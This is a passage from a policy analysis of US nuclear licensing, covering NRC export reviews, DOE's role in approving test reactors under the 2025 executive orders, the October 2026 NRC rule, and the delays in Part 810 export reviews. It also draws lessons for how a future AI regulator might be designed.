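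In 1980, most commissioners wanted to give up export licensing because it distracted them from safety. GAO counted the applications that the commissioners had personally reviewed and approved since the 1978 Act.

| Period | All exports licensed or amended | Reviewed by commissioners | Share of all exports | Share of major exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1978 to March 1979 | 512 | 53 | 10.4% | 60.2% |
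| March 1979 to February 1980 | 698 | 49 | 7.0% | 57.0% |
| March 1980 to 10 February 1981 | 500 | 38 | 7.6% | 35.8% |

The commissioners handled about one export a week in the first year and fewer by the third, as they delegated more of the major cases to staff. The office that did most of the export work had 12 professionals and 3 support staff, in an agency with about 3,300 authorized positions. A few lawyers and safeguards specialists in other offices also worked on exports. Exports therefore took few staff away from reactor safety.

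We can learn less about the commissioners from these figures, which cover only approvals and so leave out the Tarapur applications that the NRC sent to the President. They also count a simple renewal the same as the Philippine reactor. In May 1980, fourteen months after Three Mile Island, the commissioners wrote several separate opinions on the Philippines and several more on India within ten days. Nobody recorded how many hours they spent on them. The majority's complaint was probably accurate for weeks like those, but not for the job as a whole.

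A new AI regulator could expect the same pattern if its staff decided routine chip exports under clear rules. Its leaders would decide the disputed cases, and chips might produce many more of these than nuclear exports do, since BIS now reviews sales to China case by case.

### Doubts about international inspections

The first condition in section 127 is that IAEA safeguards "will be applied" to the export. In 1981 the NRC began to doubt how well the IAEA's inspections worked, but it was not sure the law allowed it to act on that doubt. The condition could mean only that the buyer had signed an inspection agreement, which the NRC could easily check, or that the inspections had to be good enough to detect a diversion of material, which the NRC mostly lacked the information to judge.

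GAO had asked Congress to settle how much the effectiveness of safeguards should count in licensing. In August, Palladino, the NRC's new chairman, told a House subcommittee that he and Ahearne supported the request (Palladino, 1981). In November he wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the NRC's concerns, and the NRC began an internal review.

The results went to the committee in March 1982. In its letter, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1982) admitted that it rarely had much specific information from the IAEA about inspections in a particular country or plant, because the IAEA kept it confidential. The commission would keep accepting an inspection agreement as enough to meet the first condition. It would consider what it knew about the quality of inspections when deciding the more general question of whether an export would harm American security. Staff were to give difficult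 cases more scrutiny, refer them to the commissioners, and ask the executive branch just before a decision whether anything new had emerged.

The NRC remained dependent on the departments it was supposed to check. It said it would continue to rely on the executive branch for information about buyers' intentions and capabilities, and for assessments of how well safeguards were working. This dependence had mattered less in the Tarapur case, because India had publicly refused full-scope safeguards and the dispute was about the law. A commission with no information of its own would find it much harder to contradict the State Department about a secret program or a weak inspection.

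Bradford again disagreed with his colleagues. He thought the NRC could not find that safeguards "will be applied" if it knew they were likely to be ineffectual. He would have withheld approval from exports for heavy-water reactors that can be refueled while running, which makes it harder for inspectors to keep track of the fuel, and from any export that would leave separated plutonium in a country without nuclear weapons. Only the President could then have approved these exports, so the override would have become the normal procedure for them instead of a rare exception. The majority kept to the narrower reading.

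## How security and promotional agencies share in domestic nuclear licensing

Only the NRC can license reactors that sell electricity, so for those reactors the law still separates safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power, as it has since 1974. In practice, that separation has weakened since May 2025. The Department of Energy (DOE), which promotes nuclear power, now authorizes test reactors for private companies, and the NRC has agreed to build on DOE's reviews when those companies seek commercial licenses. Congress has also given DOE and the State Department a veto over one kind of domestic license, on national security grounds.

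### Which reactors need an NRC license

The Atomic Energy Act requires any "person" who builds or runs a reactor to have an NRC license, but its definition of "person" leaves out DOE. Section 110 also exempts contractors who run a facility "under contract with and for the account of" the department. DOE therefore approves its own research reactors under its own safety rules. *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025) names two that the NRC has never licensed: the High Flux Isotope Reactor in Tennessee and the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho.

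*Beyond the NRC* (2026), a guide to these exemptions by the law firm Orrick, calls DOE's authority "narrowly circumscribed." Section 202 of the 1974 law that created the NRC requires an NRC license for a DOE demonstration reactor if it operates as part of a utility's power system, or in any other way "for the purpose of demonstrating the suitability for commercial application" of the design. The second condition is more open to argument because it depends on the reactor's purpose rather than on a grid connection that anyone can check.

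The Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, has a separate exemption. The President can authorize it to build or acquire reactors for military purposes, and NRC regulations require no license for them. The Army built and ran eight reactors this way between 1957 and 1976. For each one, the operator sent a hazard report to the AEC, which approved it internally and out of public view.

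| Reactor | Who approves it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial power reactor | NRC | 94 in 2025 |
| Research reactor at a university, hospital or private laboratory | NRC | Most of the 29 research and test reactors that the NRC regulated in 2025 |
| DOE research reactor | DOE | High Flux Isotope Reactor, Advanced Test Reactor |
| Private test reactor under DOE's control that sells no power | DOE, on the President's 2025 reading of section 202 | Reactor Pilot Program |
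| Reactor for military purposes | Defense, with the President's authorization | The Army's planned Janus reactors |

Military projects don't always use the exemption. The Air Force plans to get an NRC license for a small reactor at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska, while DOE is authorizing Project Pele, a mobile reactor for the military. Some of the new base reactors may also send surplus electricity to the commercial grid. Ponangi and Lutz point out that this raises new questions about how the NRC and the Defense Department would divide responsibility.

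### The reactor pilot program

President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power on 23 May 2025. Executive Order 14301, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), did the most to move the boundary between DOE and the NRC. In it, the President found that advanced reactors built under DOE's auspices would be for research, not for demonstrating commercial suitability, as long as they produced no commercial electricity. He reasoned that the country had built so few of these reactors that testing them would establish only "fundamental technological viability." Congress had not changed section 202, but the President reinterpreted its test about purpose while leaving its test about the grid alone.

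The order also required DOE to set up a pilot program outside the national laboratories and approve at least three reactors, with the goal of each reaching criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) by 4 July 2026. In August 2025, DOE chose eleven projects from ten companies. It later announced in *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump's Directive* (2026) that four reactors had met the deadline.

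In March 2026 DOE said it would expand the pilot, along with a similar one for fuel plants, into the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad. According to Nuclear News' *Nuclear EOs* (2026), the Launch Pad works much like the pilots but will stay open to developers in the coming years. This turns a one-time program with a deadline into a continuing alternative to the NRC for companies that want to build a first reactor.

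DOE describes the pilot as a new pathway "to fast-track commercial licensing", which is hard to reconcile with the President's finding that the reactors are for research. Beyond Nuclear (2026), which opposes nuclear power, and twelve other organizations raised this objection in comments to the NRC. They argued that section 202 gives the NRC jurisdiction over this kind of reactor, and that every earlier commercial demonstration with DOE funding had gone through the NRC.

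Some of the groups' examples support their case better than others. TerraPower's Natrium plant in Wyoming, which got an NRC construction permit in March 2026, is meant to supply a utility, so it would need an NRC license under anyone's reading of the statute. Kairos Power's Hermes is a better comparison because it is a test reactor that will sell no electricity, yet Kairos still got an NRC permit for it in 2023. But a company may want the NRC's approval for business reasons even where the law doesn't require it. The groups have the stronger argument on the statute's wording, but it is uncertain whether a court would overrule the President's finding.

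Executive Order 14299 gave the military a similar push. The Army must have a reactor running at a domestic base by 30 September 2028, according to the State of Oklahoma's summary, *Executive Order 14299*. DOE had ninety days to name federal sites for reactors and aims to have one running at the first site within thirty months.

### What the October 2026 rule requires

A developer that has tested a reactor under DOE still needs an NRC license to sell it commercially. Section 5(d) of Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), narrows the NRC's review of designs that DOE or Defense has tested and that have been shown to work safely. The NRC "shall focus solely on risks that may arise from new applications" and not revisit risks that the departments have already addressed.

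The same order brought some promotion back into the NRC. It told the commission to consider, along with safety, the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security, and to decide applications for new reactors within eighteen months. It also cut the NRC's expert advisory committee on reactor safety to the minimum the law allows. Congress had already told the NRC in 2024 to regulate in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy.

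The NRC began carrying out section 5(d) before it had a rule. *Nuclear regulator signs on to streamlined reactor licensing* (Camacho, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the NRC signed an agreement with DOE that limited NRC reviews of DOE-approved reactors to new risks, such as those from later design changes. Guidance signed in December let NRC staff observe DOE and Defense safety reviews, ask questions and submit comments. The NRC proposed the rule in April 2026 and finalized it on 22 October, after receiving 136 public submissions.

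Under the NRC rule, an application goes through these steps:

1. DOE or Defense authorizes a reactor, and the developer builds and tests it.
2. The developer applies to the NRC for a commercial license and cites the earlier authorization as evidence that the design's safety features work.
3. The application identifies how the relevant parts of that authorization satisfy NRC regulations.
4. It also identifies any changes in the design, its functions, the hazards, the site or the safety assumptions, and explains how the changed version meets NRC requirements.
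5. The NRC judges how much of its own review the earlier work covers, reviews the rest, and grants or refuses the license.

The NRC has long required special evidence for new types of reactor. A developer can either test a prototype or show, through analysis, tests or experience, that each safety feature works, that the features work together, and that there are enough data to check its computer models for both normal operation and accidents. The rule the NRC (2026) proposed in April would have made a DOE or Defense authorization a third option. The final rule improves on this by treating the authorization as evidence that the developer meets the existing requirement, and the developer must explain how it does so.

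The NRC also softened its description of the President's order. In April it wrote that section 5(d) "requires" a faster pathway and that NRC reviews "shall" focus on new risks. In October it wrote that the section "contemplates" such a pathway and that reviews "should" focus on new risks, though the order still says "shall." The NRC did not explain the change, but it may have wanted to remain free to reopen DOE's conclusions.

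A month later the NRC added guidance that matches its requirements to the departments' earlier work. The guidance is optional for applicants and covers only some basic areas of reactor safety, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026).

### Arguments over DOE's reviews

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, defends the rule as a way to avoid duplicate work. In Nuclear News' *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD* (2026), he said that the NRC would not make developers "start over from scratch" if another agency had "done the heavy lifting." By then the NRC had placed twelve staff members with DOE and DOE's pilot projects, so some NRC reviewers should already know the designs when applications arrive. The NRC expected savings for itself and applicants but could not quantify them.

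The use of test data is hard to object to, because a running reactor can reveal problems that calculations miss, and the NRC already accepted test results and operating experience as evidence. The dispute is mainly about DOE's judgments. Unlike a temperature reading, a conclusion that a certain accident is too unlikely to plan for depends on how cautious the reviewer is. The NRC said in April that it expected not to repeat "technical reviews previously performed by DOE or DOW" where they covered the same issues, and those reviews contain judgments as well as measurements.

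Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Camacho that the 2025 agreement put the NRC in "a subservient position" to DOE. Beyond Nuclear and its allies called the proposed rule a "regulatory tunnel" that would carry DOE's promotional biases into civilian licensing. DOE does have reasons to be lenient. The President gave it a deadline for having reactors running, and it counts the reactors that met the deadline as a success.

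The AEC's handling of the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1956 shows the risk of letting a sponsor review its own projects. The AEC's safety advisers warned that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could operate at its site without endangering the public. The AEC withheld the warning from the state's governor and the congressional committee that oversaw the agency, then issued a conditional construction permit. The NRC publishes its safety evaluations partly because of this history.

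A developer may also now choose the more lenient authorizer. The critics have not documented a company that did so, but Oklo's case shows how the choice could arise. In 2022 the NRC denied Oklo's application for a small reactor in Idaho because the company had not supplied enough information. DOE later accepted two Oklo projects into its pilot program. A company that the NRC rejects can now seek authorization from DOE instead. This does not prove that DOE is more lenient, since Oklo could have reapplied to the NRC with better information.

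Every developer that wants to sell power will eventually need a commercial license from the NRC, which limits this problem. By then, though, the company will have a working reactor that DOE has publicly celebrated, so the NRC will find it harder to refuse a license than if the reactor were still only a design. Criticality is also weak evidence of safety, because a reactor can reach it at very low power without producing much of the data on accidents and long-term operation that the NRC requires.

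The evidence that the NRC is too slow is also mixed. Executive Order 14300 states that only two of the reactors the NRC has authorized since 1978 have entered commercial operation. Yet in 2024 the NRC approved construction of Hermes 2, Kairos Power's second test project, in less than eighteen months, which was within the limit the President set the following year.

Whether the NRC will reject flawed DOE conclusions depends on its independence. Nieh said in April that "no other federal agency is going to tell NRC what decision to make," but there are reasons to doubt this. Beyond Nuclear cites reports that an official from the President's cost-cutting team told the commissioners he expected them to "rubber-stamp" designs that DOE or Defense had approved. The President also fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson in 2025. In May 2026, Patrick White of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental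 group, told a Senate subcommittee that the NRC no longer published all its votes on certain matters, which made its work harder to verify.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance supports the rule's aim but told the NRC that it must "visibly reinforce" its independence for the pathway to last. That is probably the right standard, and the NRC could meet it by publishing, for each license, which of DOE's conclusions it accepted and which it rechecked.

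### Licenses for Russian and Chinese fuel

The NRC's domestic licensing now also includes decisions about national security. The U.S. Congress' *Fire Grants and Safety Act of 2023* (2024) contains the ADVANCE Act, a law meant mainly to speed up nuclear licensing. Section 102 requires anyone under the NRC's jurisdiction to have a specific NRC license to own or possess enriched uranium that a Russian or Chinese entity has made outside the United States into fuel assemblies for commercial reactors.

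The NRC has 30 days after receiving an application to notify the Secretaries of Energy and State. They then have 180 days to decide jointly whether the fuel would threaten national security, which includes "physical and economic security." They must tell the NRC as soon as they decide. The NRC then has 30 days to inform five congressional committees, and must publish the decision within 15 days after that.

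The NRC cannot issue the license if the two Secretaries find a threat or if they reach no decision, even after the 180 days have passed. If they find no threat, the NRC can make its own decision. Because the Secretaries' decision has to be joint, either one can block an application by disagreeing or by not answering.

The Act requires the NRC to "consult" the Secretaries, but in effect the NRC needs their concurrence, much as it needs a favorable executive branch judgment to license an export. Section 102 has no presidential override, although the President could presumably settle the matter by instructing the two Secretaries.

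Involving them makes sense because the NRC has no special knowledge of Russian or Chinese intentions. But DOE also supports the American fuel industry, which competes with these suppliers. The phrase "economic security" is broad enough for DOE to block a foreign product partly to protect domestic companies. The NRC had its procedures for section 102 in place by the end of June 2025, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *December Regulatory Implementation Summary* (2025).

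### Foreign owners of American reactors

Congress left the security decision on foreign ownership of reactors with the NRC. The Atomic Energy Act had long barred the NRC from licensing a reactor for any company it knew or had reason to believe was foreign-owned, controlled or dominated. Section 301 of the ADVANCE Act relaxed the ban for friendly countries, and the NRC's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026) added the change to the agency's regulations.

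The NRC first checks whether a foreign person, company or government owns, controls or dominates the applicant. If so, it checks whether the owner comes from one of 37 listed countries. The list consists of India and members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. Turkey is an OECD member but is not listed, because its defense procurement agency was under American sanctions when the Act became law.

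If an applicant has an owner from a listed country, the NRC must still find that the license would not be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety, and it checks current sanctions lists as part of that finding. The application then goes through the ordinary safety review. An applicant with an owner from any other country remains ineligible unless it can remove the foreign control. The ban still covers all foreign owners of "production facilities", such as plants that reprocess spent fuel.

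The NRC treated the change as uncontroversial and issued it as a direct final rule, which would take effect on 7 July 2026 unless the agency received significant objections first. Even if objections delayed the rule, the exception would still stand because Congress wrote it into law.

No other agency has a formal vote in this procedure. The NRC depends on other departments' sanctions decisions and would probably ask those departments for intelligence about a doubtful owner. But the NRC, a safety regulator, makes the final security finding itself, as it does for exports. In the same Act, Congress let DOE and State block fuel from hostile countries but left decisions about owners from friendly countries to the NRC.

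### AI data centers on federal sites

Executive Order 14299 directs the Secretary of Energy to designate AI data centers located at DOE facilities, or operated in coordination with them, as critical defense facilities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Deploys Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025). The order is mainly about supplying these sites with nuclear power, and no AI safety licensing exists from which it could exempt them. But if Congress created an AI safety regulator, DOE or Defense might try to exempt the data centers designated under the order.

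The nuclear record suggests that such a regulator's reach would depend heavily on these exemptions, though this is an inference, since no source draws this lesson for AI. If Congress copied the Atomic Energy Act and exempted DOE and its contractors, a company that trained a powerful model in a data center on DOE land could claim to be working "for the account of" the department, even if it meant to sell the model later. If Congress made the exemption depend on whether the work was research, a President could define commercial training as research, much as President Trump did with test reactors.

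An exemption that depends on facts would be harder to stretch. The President's finding did not affect the NRC's authority over reactors that supply a utility, because nobody could plausibly describe selling electricity as research. For AI, Congress could require a license whenever a developer offers a model to the public or to commercial customers, regardless of who owned the data center or paid for the training.

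Copying the October 2026 rule would be riskier for AI than for reactors. A company that has tested a reactor under DOE has to build another one for commercial use, usually at a new site, and the NRC can review what has changed. An AI company can release an exact copy of the model it tested. A regulator that reviewed only the differences between the exempt and commercial versions might then find none in the model itself, and could examine only the new users and uses.

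DOE could also end up judging its own partners. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would have DOE test AI models, and some of those models might come from data centers that DOE hosts and has an interest in promoting. A similar conflict led Congress to break up the AEC.

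## How long shared export reviews take, and why

The records show that export reviews by several agencies are slow, as exporters complain, but they don't show that the number of agencies is the main cause. Most of the delay in approving exports of nuclear technology arose inside the Department of Energy (DOE) or while the State Department waited for promises from a foreign government. The limited evidence suggests that the NRC and Commerce typically replied in less than a month.

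### Major and minor nuclear licenses

The earliest figures cover the hardware and material that the NRC licenses. In its 1981 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, GAO found that about 85 percent of export licenses were for minor exports and were issued on time. Most licenses for major exports, such as reactors and highly enriched uranium, missed the Act's time limits, although the process was getting faster.

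GAO attributed most of the late cases to three causes: the buyer's country had not met American conditions, the case involved problems specific to one country, or an agency had unresolved questions about whether the export qualified. A single agency applying the same law would have faced the first two as well. Sharing the work could have added to the third, since each agency could raise its own questions. The Tarapur applications had all three problems.

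GAO wanted the State Department to tell foreign governments in advance which research reactors would keep getting highly enriched uranium from the United States. Officials would then settle the policy before an application arrived, which would save time however many agencies took part in the review.

### The three stages of a Part 810 review

GAO's *Nuclear Commerce* (2014), a study of DOE's reviews of nuclear technology exports under Part 810, provides the best evidence on how review time is spent. GAO examined all 89 specific authorizations that DOE granted from 2008 to 2013. DOE denied no applications in those years.

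| Stage | Who does the work | Target | Median | Longest | Took over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | DOE | 30 days | 71 days | 1,035 days | 80 of 89 |
| Interagency | State, NRC, Commerce, Defense | 30 days | 105 days | 810 days | 85 of 89 |
| Final | DOE, then the Secretary of Energy | None for the whole stage | 125 days | 921 days | 86 of 89 |

In the initial stage, DOE's National Nuclear Security Administration analyzes the application with help from the national laboratories, the department's nuclear energy office and its lawyers. It considers eight factors, including whether the buyer's country has a 123 agreement and accepts international safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear work. An application to advise the nuclear regulator of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) took 29 days because DOE had just analyzed a nearly identical one. An application to send Britain the technology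 for making fuel that contains plutonium took 186 days. Both counts start on the application date, so they include time DOE spent waiting for missing information, some of which applicants had not known to send.

DOE then sends the application to the other four agencies, which have thirty days to reply. The State Department was the slowest, with a median of 86 days. It will not concur until the foreign government promises in writing to use the technology peacefully and not to pass it on without American consent. Neither the Atomic Energy Act nor Part 810 requires these promises, but members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have agreed to obtain such assurances. Bowen points out that for ordinary reactor technology, the United States asks for a stronger promise about passing it on than the Group requires.

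The wait for a foreign government's assurance can be long. In April 2009, DOE asked the agencies about a computer program that a Chinese university wanted for teaching and research. State concurred in January 2011, about two weeks after China's assurance arrived. American officials attributed the 645-day review to the Chinese government's delay.

Deemed exports to foreign employees in the United States allow a rough estimate of how much time foreign governments' assurances add to a review, because the employee signs the assurance instead of a government. The median interagency review took 46 days for deemed exports and 126 days for all others. Getting assurances from foreign governments probably accounts for most of the 80-day difference, though the two groups of cases differ in other ways too.

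In the final stage, DOE's lawyers and its nuclear energy office review the application again, and staff prepare a recommendation for the Secretary. This was the slowest stage, although DOE already had the other agencies' views. DOE's lawyers held up ten applications over concerns about the paperwork. One of them, for Indian nationals working at an American nuclear plant, spent 241 days in final review. The Secretary approved it within two weeks of getting the staff's recommendation.

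Bowen estimated that requiring the Secretary to sign even minor cases added weeks or months. Congress seems to have since relaxed that requirement, because DOE must now report any officer to whom the Secretary has delegated a decision. DOE reported no delegations for fiscal 2019.

In one of GAO's cases, sharing the review did cause a delay. In August 2010 the Defense Department agreed to an application on the condition that the foreign nationals involved have only restricted access to information and facilities. DOE put the application on hold for ten months while Defense reconsidered, and Defense dropped the conditions in October 2011. The final stage took 634 of the application's 824 days. The law gave Defense only a right to be consulted, so DOE could have gone ahead without its agreement, but in practice DOE treated the consultation almost as a veto.

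Foreign policy caused another of the longest delays. DOE suspended its review of an application to send nuclear fuel specifications to Russia after Russia's military action in Georgia in August 2008, and resumed it in 2010. A single licensing agency would presumably have suspended the review too.

### How much the division of authority explains

GAO's three medians add up to 301 days, of which DOE's two stages account for 196, or about 65 percent. The sum only approximates the median for the whole process, because medians of separate stages need not add up to it. But Bowen found a similar split in later data that DOE released under the Freedom of Information Act. Applications from 2014 to 2017 spent an average of 86 days waiting for DOE to start, 50 days in its initial review, 172 days with the other agencies and 138 days in final review. DOE's share, including the initial wait, was about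 61 percent.

The same data include each agency's average response time, though for only twelve applications, half of them deemed exports:

- Commerce took 19 days;
- the NRC took 24 days;
- Defense took 66 days;
- State took 73 days.

The response times behind State's average vary widely. State replied in 29 and 17 days for two ordinary exports to the UAE, but took 206, 293 and 308 days for three exports to other countries. The UAE had agreed in 2010 to standard wording for its promises, so State no longer had to negotiate them for each export.

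This evidence only partly supports the industry's account of the problem. In the Nuclear Energy Institute's *New Study Calls for Reforms to Speed Up Nuclear Exports*, the lawyer Elina Teplinsky argues that DOE is one of five agencies whose approval an exporter needs, and so gets the blame for a process it can't adequately control. DOE couldn't make the Chinese government answer, but it did control the two stages that took most of the time. Of the other four agencies, only State could legally block an application.

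The long-term record also makes it hard to blame the number of agencies. Bowen calculated that specific authorizations took about 130 days on average in the 1990s and close to 400 in the years up to 2014. The law called for the same agencies to take part throughout. (In late 2015 Congress added the Director of National Intelligence for exports to Russia and China, but by then most of the increase had already happened.)

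Bowen attributes part of the increase to a change in the order of the steps. Until about 2005, DOE processed an application while State sought assurances from the foreign government, and the Secretary of Energy could sign "subject to the receipt of assurances." After that, the Secretary signed only once the assurances had arrived, so the waits came one after another.

Some of this increase comes from how Bowen had to measure it. The count ends when the Secretary signs. Before 2005, companies learned sooner that their own government had agreed, but even with a signed authorization they might still have had to wait for the foreign government before starting work. The older average leaves out that wait, so the real wait grew by less than the averages show, though nobody seems to have worked out how much less.

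### What DOE achieved without removing an agency

The Department of Energy (DOE) later cut its processing times while keeping all the reviewing agencies. Its annual report to Congress, *Transfers of Civil Nuclear Technology* (2019), gives an average processing time of eight months for fiscal 2018, more than 40 percent below the previous year. DOE credited the improvement partly to removing duplicate reviews, setting realistic deadlines and running reviews at the same time where possible.

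| Period | Average for approved applications | When the count starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | About 130 days | Date of application |
| Years up to 2014 | Close to 400 days | Date of application |
| 2014 to May 2017 | 493 days | Date of application |
| Fiscal 2018 | 8 months | Once DOE has all necessary information |
| Fiscal 2019 | 9 months | Once DOE has all necessary information |
| Fiscal 2020 | 9 months | Once DOE has all necessary information |

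The later count starts when the applicant has supplied everything DOE needs, so it leaves out some of the waiting that Bowen and GAO included. DOE compared its own figures from year to year, so the improvement since 2017 is probably real, but it is smaller than comparing the later count with Bowen's 493 days would suggest.

In fiscal 2019, three approvals for China raised the average review time from six months to nine. The Department of Energy's *Transfers of Civil Nuclear Technology* (2020) explains that these three, out of 24 approvals that year, had been on hold until the government announced a new policy on nuclear cooperation with China in October 2018. The averages imply that the three reviews averaged roughly two and a half years, though rounding makes this figure uncertain. Most of that time was presumably spent waiting for the government to decide its policy.

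By then, DOE said the largest source of delay was waiting for foreign governments' promises. GAO had found that DOE's final review was the slowest stage, but both could be true, because DOE had since shortened its own reviews and had little control over how quickly other governments responded. DOE also has an obvious interest in attributing the largest delay to someone outside the department.

The average review times cover only approved applications. Of the 48 applications DOE closed in fiscal 2019, the Secretary approved 24 and denied four, applicants withdrew 15, and DOE returned five without a decision. Nobody has reported how many of the 15 withdrawals were due to delay, and those would be the cases where delay did the most harm.

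The Department of Energy's *Transfers of Civil Nuclear Technology* (2021) reported the same nine-month average for the 15 authorizations from fiscal 2020. More recent official averages are hard to find, so it is unclear whether reviews have since become faster.

Companies lose business and staff while they wait. One exporter told GAO that Chinese clients had advised it not to bid if the bid would need a specific authorization. An Indian engineer at an American nuclear plant needed one to do the full job, but it took fourteen months, and the engineer quit before it came through.

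The industry also compares DOE with licensing authorities abroad, but those comparisons are less reliable than they look. The 2012 study for the Nuclear Energy Institute listed official limits rather than actual processing times: 15 days in South Korea, 25 to 45 in Russia and 90 in Japan. DOE's own targets, including 30 days for giving the Secretary a recommendation, added up to about 90 days before the Secretary's decision, but the actual process took more than three times as long. South Korean and Russian exporters may well get faster answers, especially from governments that own them, but the study does not show how much faster.

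DOE can work quickly when it wants to. The Nuclear Energy Institute described a case in which DOE let American companies respond within 45 days to a Saudi request for information about reactors. That speed doesn't show how carefully the agencies reviewed the case.

### The thirty-day clock in Executive Order 14299

President Trump tried to shorten Part 810 reviews with one of his May 2025 nuclear orders, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025). Section 8 requires the Secretary of Energy to approve or deny each technology transfer within thirty days. The thirty days begin only when DOE has a complete application and has finished its "required accompanying analysis," and they exclude time spent waiting for State's concurrence or for the foreign government's promises.

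GAO's medians give a rough idea of how much of the old delay the order's thirty-day limit could remove. The limit doesn't cover DOE's 71 days of initial review, which come before it starts, or State's 86 days. That leaves 144 of the 301 days: about 19 days of the interagency stage and the 125 days of final review. If DOE did that work in thirty days, it would save 114 days, or about 38 percent. An exporter would still wait about 187 days, more than six times the limit.

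Even this estimate may be too generous. The order does not define the "required accompanying analysis." DOE might take it to include the recommendation that staff prepare for the Secretary in the final stage, and the time limit would then start only after almost all the work was done. It would cover little more than the Secretary's own decision, which took less than two weeks in the case of the Indian nationals. DOE had also removed some of the old delay by 2020, so there is less delay left to remove.

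The order sets no penalty for a late decision, and by its terms nobody can use it to enforce a right against the government. DOE had missed its earlier thirty-day targets about nine times out of ten. A President's order may carry more weight than a department's own procedures, but officials could meet its deadline by taking longer over the analysis that comes first.

Other parts of section 8 put more pressure on the State Department. It must "aggressively pursue" at least twenty new 123 agreements by the end of the next Congress, in January 2029, and use the government's resources to promote the American nuclear industry abroad. The order sets no deadline for State's concurrences, but State must also help sell American nuclear exports. Officials might respond by pressing foreign governments for their promises sooner, which would be useful, or by accepting weaker ones. The order gives no guidance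 on how to choose.

### Exempting whole countries

DOE can avoid the review by giving a country general authorization. A company can then share ordinary reactor technology with customers there and has thirty days to report doing so. It still needs a specific authorization for enrichment, reprocessing and a few other sensitive technologies.

To be on the generally authorized list, a country must have a 123 agreement, and the US government must have no other policy or security concerns about it, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 ‘Generally Authorized’ Destination List* (2026). China and Russia have agreements but are not on the list. DOE also considers a country's non-proliferation record and how much nuclear trade it does with the United States.

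DOE added Singapore and the Philippines in September 2025, as Morgan Lewis' *DOE Officially Welcomes Singapore and the Philippines to the ‘Generally Authorized’ Club* (2025) reported. Thailand's case shows how long the process can take:

1. The two governments signed a 123 agreement on 14 January 2025.
2. It took effect on 9 July 2025.
3. The Secretary of Energy approved general authorization on 13 April 2026.
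4. Morgan Lewis dates the official notice to 14 May, while DOE's announcement links to one published on 16 June.

Thailand waited about nine months after its agreement took effect for the Secretary of Energy to make it a generally authorized destination. The Department of Energy takes about as long, on average, to grant a single specific authorization, but the Secretary's decision covers every later transfer of ordinary reactor technology to Thailand. Companies with pending applications for such transfers could withdraw them. When the department announced the change, it counted 51 generally authorized destinations and described the addition as part of its work under section 8.

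Negotiating the agreement can take much longer. Third Way's *Nuclear Reactor Exports 101* gives an average of 400 days to negotiate and conclude one. Exemption therefore works well for countries where American companies expect a lot of business, but poorly for a single urgent sale.

Exemptions already account for most of the activity. In fiscal 2020 DOE reviewed 568 reports on generally authorized activities and approved only 15 specific authorizations. Exemptions also affect average review times. Applications for the UAE took 193 days on average from 2007 to 2015, compared with 487 for China and 505 for Russia. In 2015 DOE gave the UAE general authorization, which removed most of those quicker cases from the average, so the average could rise even if DOE handled each remaining application as fast as before.

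Under an exemption, officials learn about a transfer only after it has happened, when they can no longer prevent it, and GAO found that DOE studied few of the companies' reports in depth. Whether this is acceptable depends on how well DOE chooses the countries. It seems reasonable for ordinary reactor technology in a country that accepts inspections of all its nuclear work, since the equipment and fuel still need NRC licenses. The State Department's standard wording for the UAE was a compromise that sped up that government's promises but left each application subject to review.

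### Disputes and missing information at BIS

BIS reviews far more applications than DOE, and reviews them faster. In fiscal 2023 it processed almost 38,000, in an average of 38 days. State, Defense and Energy can all review applications to BIS, so the average shows that a shared review can be quick. It does not prove that Commerce's system is better, because many of the applications were routine.

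These departments each recommend that BIS approve an application, deny it or return it without a decision. If they disagree, the case goes through a dispute process, which GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) sets out:

1. The Operating Committee considers the case. A Commerce appointee chairs it and makes the decision, and State, Defense and Energy are represented. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and a CIA center send members who cannot vote.
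2. Any agency that disagrees with the chair's decision can take the case to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy.
3. An agency that still disagrees can go to the Export Administration Review Board, where the Secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy vote.
4. The last appeal is to the President.

Any one department can keep appealing a case until it reaches the President. The system is better than Part 810's at forcing a decision. Under similar rules, DOE could have sent Defense's conditions on foreign nationals to a committee instead of setting the application aside for ten months.

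Some officials told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denying an application in order to start a dispute and see the evidence BIS held. BIS writes reports assessing the risk that foreign buyers will misuse goods or pass them on, but it keeps these on a classified website that only a limited number of staff at Defense and Energy can open. The reports aren't attached to applications in the system that reviewers use, so an Energy official may not know that one exists. When agencies disagree, however, BIS sends them relevant information by classified email before they meet.

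Reviewing agencies had a say in export applications but lacked some of the files they needed. Officials acknowledged that this wastes time, and it also makes the number of disputes a poor measure of real disagreement. GAO did not report how often it happened. BIS accepted that no single system held everything the reviewers needed. It processes applications in its own unclassified system, while the other departments use a classified one that belongs to Defense. The delay came from this lack of access, and adding agencies did not make it inevitable.

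BIS could also remove license conditions that the reviewing departments had won in the Operating Committee. Defense identified seven licenses where this had happened, which its officials discovered only when they looked up the old licenses as precedents. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five, saying they repeated promises the exporter had already made or did not apply to the transaction. BIS may have been right about each condition, but it had overridden the committee without telling anyone.

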